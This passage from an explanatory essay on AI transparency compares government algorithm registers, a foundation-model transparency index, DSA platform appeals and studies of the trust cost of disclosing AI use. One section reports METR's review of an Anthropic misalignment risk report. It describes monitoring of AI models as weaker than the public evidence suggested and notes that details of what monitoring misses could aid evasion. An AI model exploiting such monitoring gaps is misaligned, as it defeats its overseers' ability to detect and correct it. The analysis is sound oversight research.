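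Both registers began with large gaps. The Netherlands Court of Audit, in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), asked 70 public organisations which AI systems they used and counted 433, of which only 5% were in the register. In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that departments had published 33 records by January 2025. Both registers have grown since, but they aren't necessarily more complete. As with the New York employers, a missing entry could mean that a department has no algorithm to report or that it hasn't reported one. The Dutch figure is valuable because the auditors asked organisations directly, which gave them a count to compare with the register.

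New York City also relies on its own agencies to report the AI tools they use, and its inventory remains incomplete, according to City & State (2026). The city says, however, that its March report listed a record number of tools.

The British form includes a question about how members of the public can appeal a decision or have it reviewed. A department can answer that the question doesn't apply because its staff make the final decision. The same argument keeps many decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The Dutch form has fields for how humans oversee the system and whom to contact. Dutch administrative law separately requires official decisions to include instructions for objecting, so citizens should find their route of appeal in the decision letter, regardless of what the register contains.

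A register could still give her an argument. If an entry showed that the agency's system used her postcode, she could ask why. But she would first have to suspect that software was involved, and then work out which of several hundred entries described it. The entry would list the kinds of data the system uses, but not what it had recorded about her. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses a distinction drawn by David Heald, a scholar of public sector accounting, between nominal transparency, which requires only that an organisation has published the information, and effective transparency, which also requires people who can understand and use it.

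By that test, the registers are mostly nominal for the people the systems judge. Neither register counts the objections that began with one of its entries, so there is no equivalent of the platforms' appeal figures. Their readers are more likely to be journalists, researchers and campaigners, who can take up a problem for a whole group. One such organisation in Britain, the Public Law Project, built its own register from freedom of information requests and other sources, and opened it in 2023 with 41 tools. That suggests the official records weren't meeting demand for this information.

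### Companies that report on their own models

Companies that develop AI models also publish reports on them. These reports are even further removed from decisions about individuals, and much of what they disclose concerns risks to everyone.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how it built its main model (the data, labour and computing power), the model's capabilities and risks, and its use after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, reports that the average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training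 data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers changed the indicators between the two editions and added companies they hadn't scored before, such as xAI and DeepSeek. Still, IBM's score of 95 shows that a company could meet the new criteria if it wanted to.

A high score means that a company has disclosed a lot, not that its model is safe or that anyone can act on the information. In the first edition, published in 2023, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues reported that no developer disclosed significant information about how users could seek redress for harm. An index like this can shame a company into publishing more, and Bovens's definition of accountability counts the threat of public disgrace as a possible consequence. But companies in the middle of the table have little to fear from it, and Wan and colleagues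 suggest that several leading developers are content to stay there because they score high enough to avoid embarrassment.

Somebody also has to check whether a company's disclosures support its conclusions. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

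METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing what the monitoring misses might help someone evade it. Even so, a careful reader of the public version would have come away more reassured about the monitoring than someone who had seen the full evidence.

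On the other hand, Anthropic let an outsider see unflattering material and publish an unflattering opinion of it. Somewhat like the sock shop with its refund policy, it took a risk that a company interested only in reassuring people would have avoided. But the shop has to refund dissatisfied customers, whereas METR can't make Anthropic improve its monitoring, delay a model or even publish the missing examples. Customers and investors who read the review and care about it can take their money elsewhere, and legislators can change the rules. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets the state's attorney general seek fines from large developers that make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. That provision would not apply to a report that makes only true statements but offers too little evidence.

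People who would suffer if the conclusion were wrong have no procedure for disputing it. Most of them also could not judge the evidence, so they depend on reviewers such as METR, much as shareholders depend on auditors. However, auditors usually have a legal right to see a company's books.

### Which disclosures lead to changes

| Disclosure | What someone can do with it | How much people use it |
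|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audits and notices | Complain to the city, which can fine the employer; the hiring decision stands | Two complaints in two years |
| DSA statements of reasons | Make the platform look again, and get the post or account back | 45 million complaints with known outcomes in six months, 39% reversed |
| DSA dispute bodies | Get an independent ruling that the platform may ignore | About 15,000 disputes in six months |
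| Dutch and British registers | Look for arguments to use in an ordinary objection | Nobody counts |
| AI developers' reports | Criticise the company in public | A few expert reviewers |

The DSA's complaint system is used far more than the others, and the quality of its statements can't fully explain this, since many of them are vague. A user whose post disappears knows that something happened and who did it, and the platform sends her a statement that includes where to complain. A job seeker in New York, by contrast, may never learn that a tool scored her.

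The scale of moderation exaggerates the contrast, since hundreds of millions of decisions will produce a great many complaints even if only a small share are contested. Platforms also have little to lose by reversing a decision. TikTok can easily restore a holiday photo, while an employer that reverses a rejection may have to turn down the person it has already hired. If a bank copied the platforms' complaint system, its reviewers might be much less willing to reverse decisions.

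These figures don't show that people appealed because of what they had read. Some surely appealed without looking at the statement. A platform could test this by sending a random half of its users a more specific statement and comparing how many wrong decisions each half got overturned.

### What it costs to be frank

Organisations often have a selfish reason to disclose as little as they can. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments on how trust changes when people or firms disclose that they used AI in their work. Participants judged professors, job applicants, analysts, designers and investment funds, among others, and consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who said nothing. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect, even by adding that a human had checked the work. The effect was smaller, but still present,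 among people with a favourable attitude to technology.

Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy. In their account, admitting to using AI makes people think the work was not done in the proper way. The experiments don't show whether the lost trust was deserved, since a professor who grades essays with AI may grade them better or worse than before. They also concern a bare admission, which gives the reader nothing to check, so they don't show whether people would react differently to an itemised notice with a working appeal.

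To contest an automated decision, a person first needs to be told that software made it. But an organisation that judges its notices by trust ratings will find that leaving this out works best. Treating trust as the reward for openness is therefore risky, because a company that discloses automated rejections in order to gain trust will stop once it sees the ratings.

However, one finding was that people lost even more trust in someone whose use of AI was revealed by a third party than in someone who admitted it. Let *D* be the harm to an organisation's reputation from disclosing, *X* the harm from being found out, and *p* the chance of being found out. An organisation that cares only about its reputation will keep quiet whenever *pX* is less than *D*. If exposure does one and a half times as much harm as disclosure, keeping quiet is the better choice unless the chance of exposure is above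 two-thirds. The chance was far lower than that for an employer in New York in the years when three-quarters of test calls about hiring tools were misdirected.
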